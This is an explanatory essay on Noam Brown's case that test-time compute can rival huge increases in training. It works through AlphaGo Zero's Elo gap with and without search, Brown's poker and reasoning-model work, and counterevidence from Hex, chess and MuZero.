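# Noam Brown's argument for test-time compute from AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search

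## What the AlphaGo Zero paper measured

AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, introduced it in October 2017. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search procedure, which uses those evaluations to look ahead before each move. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for the "raw network", which played without lookahead. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score between them. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built programs for poker and Diplomacy, uses the gap between AlphaGo Zero's two ratings to argue that giving a trained system more time to compute can improve it as much as an enormous increase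 in training.

The argument depends on the difference between training compute and test-time compute. Training compute is the computation used to produce a system before anyone uses it. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is what the finished system uses for each move or answer. The amounts can differ greatly. AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and shogi, used 5,000 of Google's neural-network chips (Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs) to generate practice games, and the finished system played on four (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

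Language models spend much of their test-time compute on writing. A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a useful chain of thought before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well.

### Go, and a network with two outputs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the typical number of legal moves at about 250 per turn and the typical game at about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences. Go also has no running score. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo on a sabbatical,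 stresses in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* that nobody really knows who has won until close to the end.

Game programs have long handled such trees by pairing a search function with an evaluation function, which scores a position so that the search can stop there. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces this design from Alan Turing's 1952 paper to Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go programs lacked good evaluation functions and stayed around strong amateur level for years.

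AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the current position and the recent history of the board, and produces two outputs. One is a list of move probabilities, p, covering all 361 points and the option to pass. The other is an evaluation of the position, v, a single number that predicts the winner. It is close to +1 if the player to move should win and close to −1 if that player should lose. In the rating tournament, the raw network played the move with the highest probability.

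### One simulation, step by step

The full program chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations using the network as a guide. The search builds a tree from the current position by repeating a routine, called a simulation, thousands of times. For each move in the tree, the program stores the network's prior probability P, the number N of simulations that have gone through the move, and the average value Q of the positions those simulations reached.

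A simulation begins with selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, then does the same at the next position, and so on down the tree. U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention:

U = c × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N)

The constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and a position has 100 visits. Move A has P = 0.5, N = 80 and Q = 0.10, so its bonus is about 0.06 and its total 0.16. Move B has P = 0.1, N = 4 and Q = 0.05, so its bonus is 0.20 and its total 0.25. The next simulation goes through B, even though A has the higher Q so far. B's bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search returns to A if B's Q doesn't improve.

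When the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, with a branch for every legal move. This step is called expansion. In the next step, evaluation, the network runs once on the new position. Its move probabilities become the P values of the new branches, and its v becomes the result of the simulation. Older Go programs got that result by playing fast, random games to the end, which is where the name "Monte Carlo" comes from, but AlphaGo Zero doesn't use these playouts. In the last step, backup, the program carries v back up the path, adds one to N for every move along it and recomputes each Q, counting what is good for one player as bad for the other.

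When time runs out, the program plays the most visited move. The search can correct the network because a move with a high prior keeps getting visits only if the positions further down the tree are also evaluated well. Averaging also helps because errors in single evaluations tend to cancel over a large subtree, as Silver and colleagues point out for AlphaZero.

### The search as teacher

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It began with random weights and played against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. Every position from these games gave the network two targets. The first was π, the share of the search's visits that each move had received. The second was z, the eventual winner. Training adjusted the network to reduce

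(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the predicted winner towards the real one. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's. If the network gave a move 10% and the search then spent 60% of its visits there, training pushes the 10% up towards 60%. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, and those searches supply better targets. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as its own teacher.

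The raw network, rated 3,055, does no search when it picks a move, but it was trained to predict the moves that a search of 1,600 simulations would choose. The version in the rating tournament learned from 29 million games. At 150 moves a game, the searches in its training used roughly seven trillion network evaluations.

### The ratings

The AlphaGo Zero paper describes two versions of the program, which later accounts sometimes confuse. The smaller version had 20 residual blocks (groups of layers whose input is added to their output) and trained for three days. It beat AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. The famous ratings are for the larger version, which had 40 blocks and trained for about 40 days, with 64 GPU workers and 19 parameter servers updating its weights.

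Silver and colleagues entered the larger version in an internal tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. The last column below applies the Elo formula, explained in the next part, to their ratings.

| Player | Elo rating | Hardware during play | Known for | Expected score against AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | | |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | beating top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 13% |
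| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | beating Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 1 in 4,100 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | beating Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 1 in 127,000 |
| Raw network | 3,055 | one evaluation per move | | 1 in 211,000 |

Four TPUs make a modest machine, since DeepMind (2018) likened a first-generation TPU to one Nvidia Titan V graphics card for running a trained network.

The ratings have some connection to human play. The team fixed AlphaGo Fan and three older programs at their ratings from the 2016 tournament, which used a scale based on a rating of 2,908 for Fan Hui, then the European champion. They also included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings become inflated when programs mostly play related programs. On this scale, the raw network is 147 points above Fan Hui, a professional player, even though the network doesn't look any moves ahead.

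AlphaGo Zero's network without search was also rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 GPUs. This comparison can be read as an example of better training substituting for a very large search.

### What a gap of 2,130 points means

The Elo formula gives a player's expected score, which in a game without draws is the chance of winning. Coulom, in *Bayesian Elo Rating*, the guide to the program that calculated these ratings, writes it as

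E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, as *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains. For the raw network against the full program, D is 5,185 − 3,055 = 2,130. Dividing by 400 gives 5.325, and 10^5.325 is about 211,000. The raw network should win about one game in 211,000.

The formula printed in the AlphaGo Zero paper uses the exponential function instead of a power of ten, which would make the answer 1 in 206. But the paper also equates a 200-point gap with a 75% chance of winning. A power of ten gives 76% for that gap and the exponential gives 62%, so the team almost certainly used a power of ten.

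Nobody could measure odds like these head to head. If games lasted 150 moves and the searching side took five seconds for each of its moves, one machine would need about two and a half years to play 211,000 games, and the side without search would be expected to win only one. In any match of practical length, the searching side would win every game, a result that fits every sufficiently large rating gap about equally well. Coulom's program deals with this by assuming beforehand that players are probably close in strength, so it takes many games to establish a large difference. In the guide's example, one win in one game puts two players 82 points apart, and ten wins in ten games put them 338 apart.

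The evidence for the 2,130-point gap therefore has to come largely from games against opponents rated in between. The rating program fits all the ratings together, but in effect it adds up the steps between neighboring players. AlphaGo Fan is rated 89 points above the raw network, AlphaGo Lee 595 above Fan, AlphaGo Master 1,119 above Lee, and AlphaGo Zero 327 above Master. The corresponding odds are about 1.67, 30.7, 627 and 6.57 to one, which multiply to about 211,000 to one. AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 in a separate 100-game match with two hours per player, which implies a gap of 363 points and is a decent independent check on the last step. The step from Lee to Master is less certain, because Lee should win only about one game in 630 and no other player in the tournament is rated between them.

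Multiplying odds up a ladder also assumes that differences in strength add up from one opponent to the next. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) identifies transitivity as Elo's central assumption and rock-paper-scissors as the case where it fails completely. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show that Elo can misjudge even games with a clear order of strength, because a clear order does not make the gaps between players additive. I would therefore treat the figure of 211,000 only as the Elo model's extrapolation. It still seems safe to conclude that the full program beats its raw network practically every time, and that there is room for several distinct levels of play between the two.

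### What the comparison isolates

Both players use the same network with the same weights, so the gap between their ratings measures what search adds during play. The 2016 paper made a less controlled comparison. Silver and colleagues rated the first AlphaGo's move-choosing network at 1,517 alone and the full single-machine program at 2,890. But the full program also used random playouts and a second network for evaluating positions, so the 1,373-point difference reflects extra knowledge as well as search. AlphaGo Zero's search uses only one network. Its comparison is still slightly imperfect, because the raw player uses only the network's move probabilities and ignores its prediction of the winner.

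The paper gives the thinking time but not the number of simulations, so the extra test-time compute behind the 2,130-point gain can only be estimated. At the self-play speed of 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, five seconds would allow 20,000. At AlphaZero's speed of about 16,000 Go positions a second on four TPUs, five seconds would allow 80,000, though a 40-block network would run more slowly. A fair guess is that search used tens of thousands of simulations per move, compared with one evaluation for the raw network. The two ratings don't show whether most of the gain came in the first hundred simulations or built up steadily.

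The comparison also doesn't show how strong a network could become if it were trained to play alone, as Liu and Wang (2026) later did in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*. DeepMind chose AlphaGo Zero's network for its strength with search. Each new candidate played 400 games against the current network, with both sides using 1,600 simulations a move, and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. DeepMind would have rejected a candidate that played better alone but guided the search worse. The team also didn't keep adding training compute with the search switched off to see when, or whether, the raw network would reach a rating of 5,185. That measurement is needed to calculate an exchange rate, meaning the extra training compute that would give the same improvement as a given amount of test-time compute.

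## Brown's argument, from poker to reasoning models

Brown learned to value thinking time from poker, before AlphaGo Zero existed. In 2015, four top professionals played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown was a graduate student. In this game, each player holds two hidden cards and may bet any amount. Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026). A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Over 80,000 hands, Claudico lost about 7,300 big blinds.

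Poker researchers at the time competed largely by building bigger models. Labs entered their programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which Brown remembers as "a competition of scaling models". The programs worked out most of their strategy before a match, then chose their moves almost instantly during play.

Search is harder to add to poker than to Go. AlphaGo Zero can look ahead from the current position because the board shows everything that matters. In poker, the best way to play a hand also depends on how the player would have played other hands. If a player makes large bets only with strong cards, opponents will soon fold to every large bet, so good play requires some large bets with weak cards too. A search that considered only the cards held would miss this. As Shurui Liu explains in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a lecture that Brown gave at Stanford in 2026, a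 poker program has to reason about hidden information and beliefs as well as moves.

In 2017, Brown and his doctoral supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, published a way to do this in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*. The program starts with a coarse strategy for the whole game. When a hand reaches a later stage, the program works out a finer strategy for the rest of it, covering all the cards either player might hold. The method is "safe" because it guarantees the finer strategy is no easier to exploit than the coarse one, and "nested" because the program repeats the calculation as the hand goes on.

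Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm built around this kind of planning, beat four top professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands in January 2017. The match ran to 120,000 hands over 20 days, and Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* gives the win's statistical significance as 99.98%. Comparing this win with Claudico's loss doesn't isolate the effect of search as well as AlphaGo Zero's ratings do, because Libratus also had a better precomputed strategy and repaired some of its weaknesses overnight. Still, in a December 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which Summify's *Noam Brown* summarizes, Brown named search as a key change between the two matches. He also noted that a Go program's Elo rating falls without search. Poker and Go need quite different search methods, but in both games search during play brought a large gain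 that bigger precomputed strategies had not.

Brown's next program, Cicero (2022), played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. It combined a small language model with a planning system that decided which actions the messages should support. Language models were by then improving quickly through larger training runs, and Brown saw the same habit he had seen in earlier poker research. In February 2023, while still at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, he said in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that researchers were scaling up training and model size while "the inference cost is still fixed". He said the methods for using extra computation in poker and Go were "relatively domain specific", and that a truly general method could make much more possible.

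### The factor of 100,000

Brown announced the move to OpenAI in a Twitter thread in July 2023 and used AlphaGo to explain the plan. The thread began with AlphaGo's 2016 win over Lee Sedol and the program's ability to think before each move. To show how much thinking helps, Brown gave AlphaGo Zero's ratings, about 5,200 Elo with search and about 3,000 without, and equated the difference with scaling up pretraining by about 100,000 times. Brown wrote that all the existing methods were limited to particular games, but that a general version for language models could bring huge benefits.

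The thread gives no calculation for its factor of 100,000, but the implied gain per doubling of training compute is easy to work out. A factor of 100,000 is about 16.6 doublings, and dividing the gap of 2,130 points by 16.6 gives about 128 Elo per doubling. At that rate, a network with twice the training compute would beat its predecessor about 68% of the time.

A simple rule of thumb gives nearly the same result. It assumes that doubling a program's compute doubles its odds against its earlier self, so that it wins two games out of three, which corresponds to a lead of 120 Elo points. The odds are then proportional to compute. The gap represents odds of about 211,000 to one, so closing it would take about 211,000 times as much compute. Brown's round figure of 100,000 is of the same order, and it probably comes from a rule of this kind, because DeepMind never trained the raw network up to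 a rating of 5,185.

The factor depends heavily on the points gained per doubling. At 100 points per doubling it would be about 2.6 million, and at 200 points only about 1,600. The calculation also assumes that the seventeenth doubling adds as many points as the first. If the gains from training a network to play without search shrink as it gets stronger, the true factor is larger, and if the network's rating levels off below 5,185, no amount of training is enough. So 100,000 is a rough estimate that assumes steady gains.

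The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was an older design that had learned from human games, so AlphaGo Zero's rating gap doesn't measure how much search helped in that match. The nearest figure for the older design is the 1,373-point difference from the 2016 paper, which search only partly explains. At 128 points per doubling, the full difference converts to a factor of about 1,700.

Even so, the trade could be very attractive. AlphaGo Zero's search multiplied the compute for each move by tens of thousands, not far from the multiplier Brown gives for training, but training starts from a much larger base. The searches in AlphaGo Zero's training used about seven trillion network evaluations, and 100,000 times that is 7 × 10^17. A game with search takes fewer than four million evaluations, at 50,000 simulations for each of the program's 75 moves. The program could play nearly 200 billion such games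 before using as many evaluations as the larger training run.

A popular chatbot that answers billions of questions a day would reach a comparable number in a few months, so the trade looks best for rare and valuable problems. Brown's examples are of this type. In the 2026 slides, he asks what inference cost people would pay for new life-saving drugs, or for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics.

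Two similar numbers are easy to confuse with the one in the thread. In *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, a TED talk recorded in October 2024, Brown also used a factor of 100,000, but for poker. He said that 20 seconds of thinking in a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. In their notes to *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview with Brown, the Latent Space hosts write that a unit of test-time compute is worth 1,000 to 10,000 times as much model size. This figure is the hosts' own, and they don't derive it from Go.

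### A general way to think for longer

In May 2024, Brown gave a lecture, *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, at the University of Washington on the role of search in games. He promised to point to uses of search in machine learning more broadly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September.

Brown explicitly connected this to Go in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview about the release. Brown said AlphaGo took about 30 seconds over a move and was noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move instantly. But it used that time for Monte Carlo tree search, which suits Go and doesn't work in poker. The neural networks behind such programs were already general, but the methods for thinking longer were still specific to particular games.

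Tree search is difficult to apply in other domains because of what it requires. AlphaGo Zero needs a list of legal moves, exact rules for what follows each one, and a usable evaluation of the resulting position. Someone writing a proof or planning an experiment has no such list, and often no reliable score for a half-finished attempt. A chain of thought doesn't require any of these. The model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, writing each step as text that it can use in the next. This is why Brown calls o1's way of thinking general.

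Brown uses majority voting, one of the simpler ways to spend more compute on a language model's answer, to show why something better was needed. In majority voting, or consensus, a model writes many solutions to the same problem and gives the most common answer. This raised the score of Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the improvement flattened out before 100 samples. Liu says this is because the samples tend to repeat the same mistakes and the correct answer may not be the most common one. If a model reaches one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

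### What makes a problem worth thinking about

Brown doesn't expect every question to benefit from more thought. The explanation in the Sequoia Capital interview is the generator-verifier gap, the difference in difficulty between finding a correct answer and recognizing one. A Sudoku puzzle has a large gap. Filling in the grid may take a lot of trial and error, but checking a finished grid takes only a moment, so someone with enough time can keep trying until a solution works. The capital of Bhutan has almost no gap. A person who doesn't know it could think for two years without becoming more accurate, because checking a guess takes the same knowledge as producing the answer. (Brown, asked for the answer, didn't know it either.)

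Most tasks lie somewhere between these two. Brown told Latent Space that thinking helps in GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken, and probably helps less in ordinary image recognition. Tic-tac-toe allows the same comparison as Go in a simpler game. GPT-4.5, which answers without a long chain of thought, played decently but made mistakes, and Brown thought models of the time needed deliberate reasoning to play perfectly. Brown left open the possibility that training could enable a later model to play perfectly without it.

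François Chaubard, a Stanford researcher, pressed Brown on this account in a 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*. Chaubard argued that a model that had seen only bubble sort, a slow way to order a list, would never arrive at merge sort, a much faster way, no matter how long it thought at test time. Brown agreed that a model trained so narrowly would probably never get beyond bubble sort, and gave this as a reason to train on diverse data. But if the model has any chance of stumbling on merge sort, the discovery is easy to recognize because the list gets sorted much faster.

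This answer is right but incomplete, because the model also needs a large enough chance of stumbling on the solution. If it finds the right idea once in a thousand attempts, a thousand attempts with a good verifier will probably succeed, but at one in 10^30 the verifier is useless in practice. Brown also accepts this, and says that a better prior, meaning better initial guesses about which directions are promising, leads to useful discoveries sooner. Training supplies the prior, so thinking time can't fully replace training.

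### The limits Brown states

Brown told Latent Space that adding reasoning to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would have gained almost nothing, just as a pigeon wouldn't get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. People who tried chain of thought on very small models saw little effect, and the benefit appeared as the models grew. The 100,000 figure is therefore hard to apply to other systems. The exchange rate would be close to zero for GPT-2, and for a strong model it depends on the model and the task.

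Money and time also limit test-time compute. A model that thinks for three weeks is expensive to run, and researchers have to wait at least that long for an experiment's result. They can run some experiments side by side, but they often need one result before they can design the next. Brown called this "the strongest case for long timelines", meaning slower progress towards very capable AI. However, models were also learning to do more with the same amount of thinking.

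The last limit concerns self-play, the part of AlphaGo's success that language models had not reproduced. Brown compared the two histories in the Latent Space interview of June 2025 and again in a Berkeley lecture that October, from which *Lecture 06* (2025) preserves the comparison as a table:

| Stage | AlphaGo | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human data | human Go games | large parts of the internet |
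| Large-scale test-time compute | Monte Carlo tree search | chain of thought |
| Self-improvement through self-play | games against itself | still missing |

Brown warns against concluding that language models need only the third stage to become superhuman, because self-play has a special guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. With suitable learning methods, programs that play each other in such games converge on a minimax strategy, which doesn't lose on average to any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option at random a third of the time. Nobody can beat that strategy in the long run, but it only breaks even against an opponent who always chooses rock.

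In Go and chess, a player clearly wants a strategy that never loses. This is less obvious even in two-player poker, because a player who exploits weak opponents makes more money. Brown says that the minimax strategy isn't useful outside two-player zero-sum games, and that the same kind of self-play in a field like mathematics would produce strange behavior. According to the notes in *Lecture 06*, Brown concludes that people's intuitions about self-play are "basically overfit" to Go and chess.

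The table also shows a problem with the 2023 comparison. The first column describes the original AlphaGo, but the well-known ratings are for AlphaGo Zero, which skipped human data and used search during self-play. AlphaGo Zero's raw network had therefore already been through the stage that language models lacked. A language model with only the first two stages is more like the original 2016 AlphaGo, whose gap between playing with and without search was smaller and less cleanly measured.

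### Scores that depend on a budget

By 2026 Brown was using the argument mainly to criticize how companies and researchers evaluate models. In a June essay, "Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute", and a talk of the same name at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown argued that a single benchmark score is incomplete if a model's performance depends on how long it thinks. Brown told The Transcript Desk that single scores made sense for GPT-2 but had been doubtful since people first got better answers by prompting models to reason step by step.

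Brown would plot each model's score against test-time compute or cost instead of reporting a single number. Suppose one model scores 60% at $1 per problem and 65% at $1,000, while another scores 50% and 85%. The first is better for cheap queries and the second for hard, valuable ones, but a table with one score per model wouldn't show this. AlphaGo Zero's ratings are two points on a similar curve, one for a single network evaluation and one for five seconds of search. Brown would also plot scores against time. Each step in a chain of thought has to wait for the one before it, while separate attempts can run at the same time. Running them together gives a faster answer but usually uses compute less efficiently.

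Test-time compute budgets now vary widely. In Brown's account, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. By 2026, scaffolds, which are programs that organize many model calls into one long task, were running for days or weeks.

Brown is most concerned about safety evaluations, which test whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. AI companies use them in their preparedness frameworks, the policies that set out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. According to Brown, evaluators typically spend less than $100 on inference, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million, enough to buy at least 100,000 times as much test-time compute. A company might also limit each query to $10 of compute, but as Brown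 and Chaubard discuss in The Transcript Desk interview, a user can get around the limit by linking many queries together and get a more capable system than the one the company tested.

Brown therefore wants evaluators to state how much inference they paid for and to project performance at larger budgets. They could measure a model at $1, $10 and $100 and extend the curve. Projecting to $10 million would extend it by five powers of ten from measurements that cover two, and such curves can flatten early, as Minerva's did with majority voting. They could also turn upwards if a task only becomes possible once the budget is large enough for the model to finish every step. Spending a lot on a few tests would give some evidence about which is happening. It would also give an early look at later systems, since Brown expects that some capabilities costing $1 million today might cost $100 a year later.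 For models that work over long periods, time is as much a problem as money. Brown's example is a model that can operate for months, where the only sure way to find out what it will do after a month is to run it for a month.

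## The case that the gap belongs to Go and tree search

Nobody has tested Brown's factor of 100,000 directly in Go. The closest experiment, in the board game Hex, suggests a smaller factor.

### An exchange rate from Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple and the board can be any size, which let Andy Jones train about 200 networks in roughly 500 GPU-hours. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones used the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying network size and training length. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing 1,024 games between each pair.

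To compare training with search, Jones took snapshots of networks trained on the 9×9 board and had them play using search trees of 1 to 512 positions. A well-trained network with a small tree could match a less trained one with a large tree. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the test-time compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15.

Applying this rate to AlphaGo Zero requires a number of simulations. Silver and colleagues give 1,600 per move for self-play, and the earlier estimate for the rated games was 20,000 to 80,000. Each factor of 15 in search is worth a factor of 10 in training, so S simulations are worth

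10^(log S / log 15)

times as much training. For 1,600 simulations the exponent is 2.72 and the result is about 530. For 20,000 it is 3.66, which gives about 4,500. Even 80,000 simulations would be worth only about 15,000 times as much training. Reaching 100,000 would take about 760,000 simulations per move.

These figures are only an illustration from another game. Jones measured trees of at most 512 positions, so 20,000 simulations is far outside that range. On Jones's fitted curve, perfect play in 9×9 Hex is about 1,900 Elo above random play, which is less than the gap between AlphaGo Zero's two ratings. Jones also varied the size of the network, while AlphaGo Zero's two players share one network.

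A second estimate from Jones's results starts from the rating gap instead of the number of simulations. While the Hex programs were still improving, ten times as much training added about 500 Elo. At that rate, closing the 2,130-point gap would take about 18,000 (10^4.26) times as much training. Jones sums up this slope by saying that a player with twice the compute wins about two games in three, though 500 points per factor of ten is closer to 70%. The rounding matters a lot, because the two-in-three rule of thumb gives a factor of 211,000 instead of 18,000.

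Brown's best reply is that the argument doesn't need the figure of 100,000. AlphaGo Zero trained for about 40 days, and 4,500 times that is nearly 500 years on the same machines. The extra training would use as many network evaluations as playing about 21 billion games with 20,000 simulations per move. This reply works, but it makes the argument depend on how little compute a single move takes to begin with, because at Jones's rate search has to grow by a larger factor than the training it replaces. Jones had expected that much less compute would be needed at test time than in training, and suggests that the difference is that search works on one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

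### Smaller gaps in other games

The gain from search also varies a lot, though in Go it seems to be reliably large. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt AlphaZero at Facebook and found that doubling the number of simulations added about 200 Elo, even for their final network. They tested between 800 and 25,600 simulations, which is five doublings, so the gain over that range alone would be about 1,000 Elo. That suggests AlphaGo Zero's gain didn't all come from the first few hundred simulations.

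The average combines different results for the two colors. When both sides used the same network, doubling White's search let White win 80–90% of the games, while doubling Black's let Black win 55–75%. Black's advantage from doubling nearly disappeared at the largest searches. Tian and colleagues suspect the cause is the 7.5 points that White receives for moving second, which may leave Black in a position it can't win however much it searches.

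Chess programs gain much less from search. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026) reports that adding MCTS to a small chess network with 3.45 million parameters raised its rating by 286 Elo at 800 simulations and 519 at 12,800. A lead of 519 points corresponds to odds of about 20 to one, compared with 211,000 to one for AlphaGo Zero. The individual ratings have margins of error of 76 to 115 points, which are far too small to explain the difference between the two results.

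Larger chess networks gain more from fewer simulations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source program, both with and without search. The table gives how much each program gains over its move-choosing network, and the average gain per doubling of simulations, counting from one.

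| Program | Simulations per move | Elo gain from search | Average per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | about 20,000–80,000 (estimated) | 2,130 | 130–150 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 | 693 | 80 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 400 | 566 | 66 |
| Alsakka's network (chess) | 800 | 286 | 30 |
| Alsakka's network (chess) | 12,800 | 519 | 38 |

Part of the difference comes from the rating scale. Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaZero paper that strong chess players often draw, which compresses chess ratings compared with those in Go. Another part comes from how the raw network picks its moves. Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero's position evaluation on its own, choosing the move that led to the worst position for the opponent. This player was 215 points stronger than the one that used only move probabilities, so looking one move ahead recovered almost a third of the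 gain from 400 simulations. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 3,055 comes from move probabilities alone, and a similar one-move check might have narrowed its gap too.

Brown has a good reply, which is that a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a lower exchange rate, because the rate also depends on how much more training raises the rating. In Alsakka's experiments, eight times as much training data added only about 90 Elo, or 30 per doubling. At that rate, matching the 519 points from search would take more than 17 doublings, a factor of about 160,000. That is higher than Brown's figure for Go, even though the gap is only a quarter of the size. The estimate is very fragile. If eight times the data really added 180 points, which is well within the uncertainty of these ratings, the factor would fall to about 400 for the same 519-point gap.

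The results from video games are harder to reconcile with Brown's argument. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that runs MCTS on a learned model instead of the game's rules. The model predicts the rewards, good moves and position values that would follow from each action. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, although it had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. But across 57 Atari games, search helped only slightly. Performance levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the network already played well with one.

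More search can make play worse. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) compared five games and found that larger searches helped in Go and Gomoku, made no difference in Pong, and hurt in Ms. Pacman once the number of simulations reached the thousands. Pong fits Brown's view that some tasks leave little to gain from thinking, because the program already gets the best possible score. In Ms. Pacman, the likely cause is that small errors in the learned model build up as the program predicts further ahead, so the extra computation adds bad information. Brown's generator-verifier gap doesn't cover this case directly, but a natural extension of it is that thinking for longer helps only while the system can still judge its intermediate steps accurately.

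### Networks that learn what search would find

If a network can learn the results of search during training, it may not need to search during play. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They took 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish, a strong chess engine, score every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move. The transformer learned to predict these scores. During play, it scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead.

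The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. In the tournament with other programs, which used a different rating scale, it was rated 2,299. AlphaZero was rated 1,777 with its move-choosing network alone and 2,470 with 400 simulations. The transformer therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap between AlphaZero without search and AlphaZero with it, though it is ten times the size of AlphaZero's network and runs about 30 times per move.

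The transformer also depends on search, but the search took place before the game. Stockfish spent the equivalent of 8,864 days producing the 15 billion training scores. AlphaGo Zero's raw network also learned from searches, as did the networks behind later programs. Searching during a game still adds strength, but Eric Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that training gradually moves the work of a large search into the network, so modern Go programs need much less computation during play.

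The transformer also remained 412 points below its teacher. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but doubling the size again added only 40. At 40 points per doubling, closing the gap would take more than 1,000 times as many parameters, and Ruoss and colleagues suspect that it may need better architectures or training methods instead of more scale. This supports Brown's side, because training can copy much of what search finds, but the last part takes a lot of compute, and someone has to run the search first.

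A fairer test would remove search from training as well. Liu and Wang did this in Go with QZero, which learns from self-play without looking ahead. Its network estimates the value of each move, and training adjusts each estimate to agree with the estimates for the position that follows. After five months of training on seven GPUs, QZero reached 5-dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang convert to a rating of about 2,000–2,100.

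Liu and Wang describe QZero's strength as comparable to AlphaGo's, but they mean AlphaGo without search, which they place at about 2,200. The 2016 AlphaGo paper gives 1,517 for the move-choosing network alone. QZero is roughly 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's raw network and 3,000 below the full program, but it used a tiny fraction of DeepMind's hardware and was still improving steadily when Liu and Wang tested it. They leave open whether learning or search uses computation more efficiently. QZero shows that a program can learn to play Go well without any search, but it gives little evidence of how far that approach can go.

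An experiment with MuZero gives some evidence that training with search works better than training without it. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training in Ms. Pacman with a method similar to QZero's, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. This version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. Search during training made a large difference in this game, even though search during play adds little in most Atari games.

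### What Go has and text lacks

The hardest objection is that tree search needs a list of moves, exact rules and reliable evaluations, which Go provides and text usually doesn't. Text is also harder to search because there are more choices at each step. A Go program has at most 362 options, counting the pass, while a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands.

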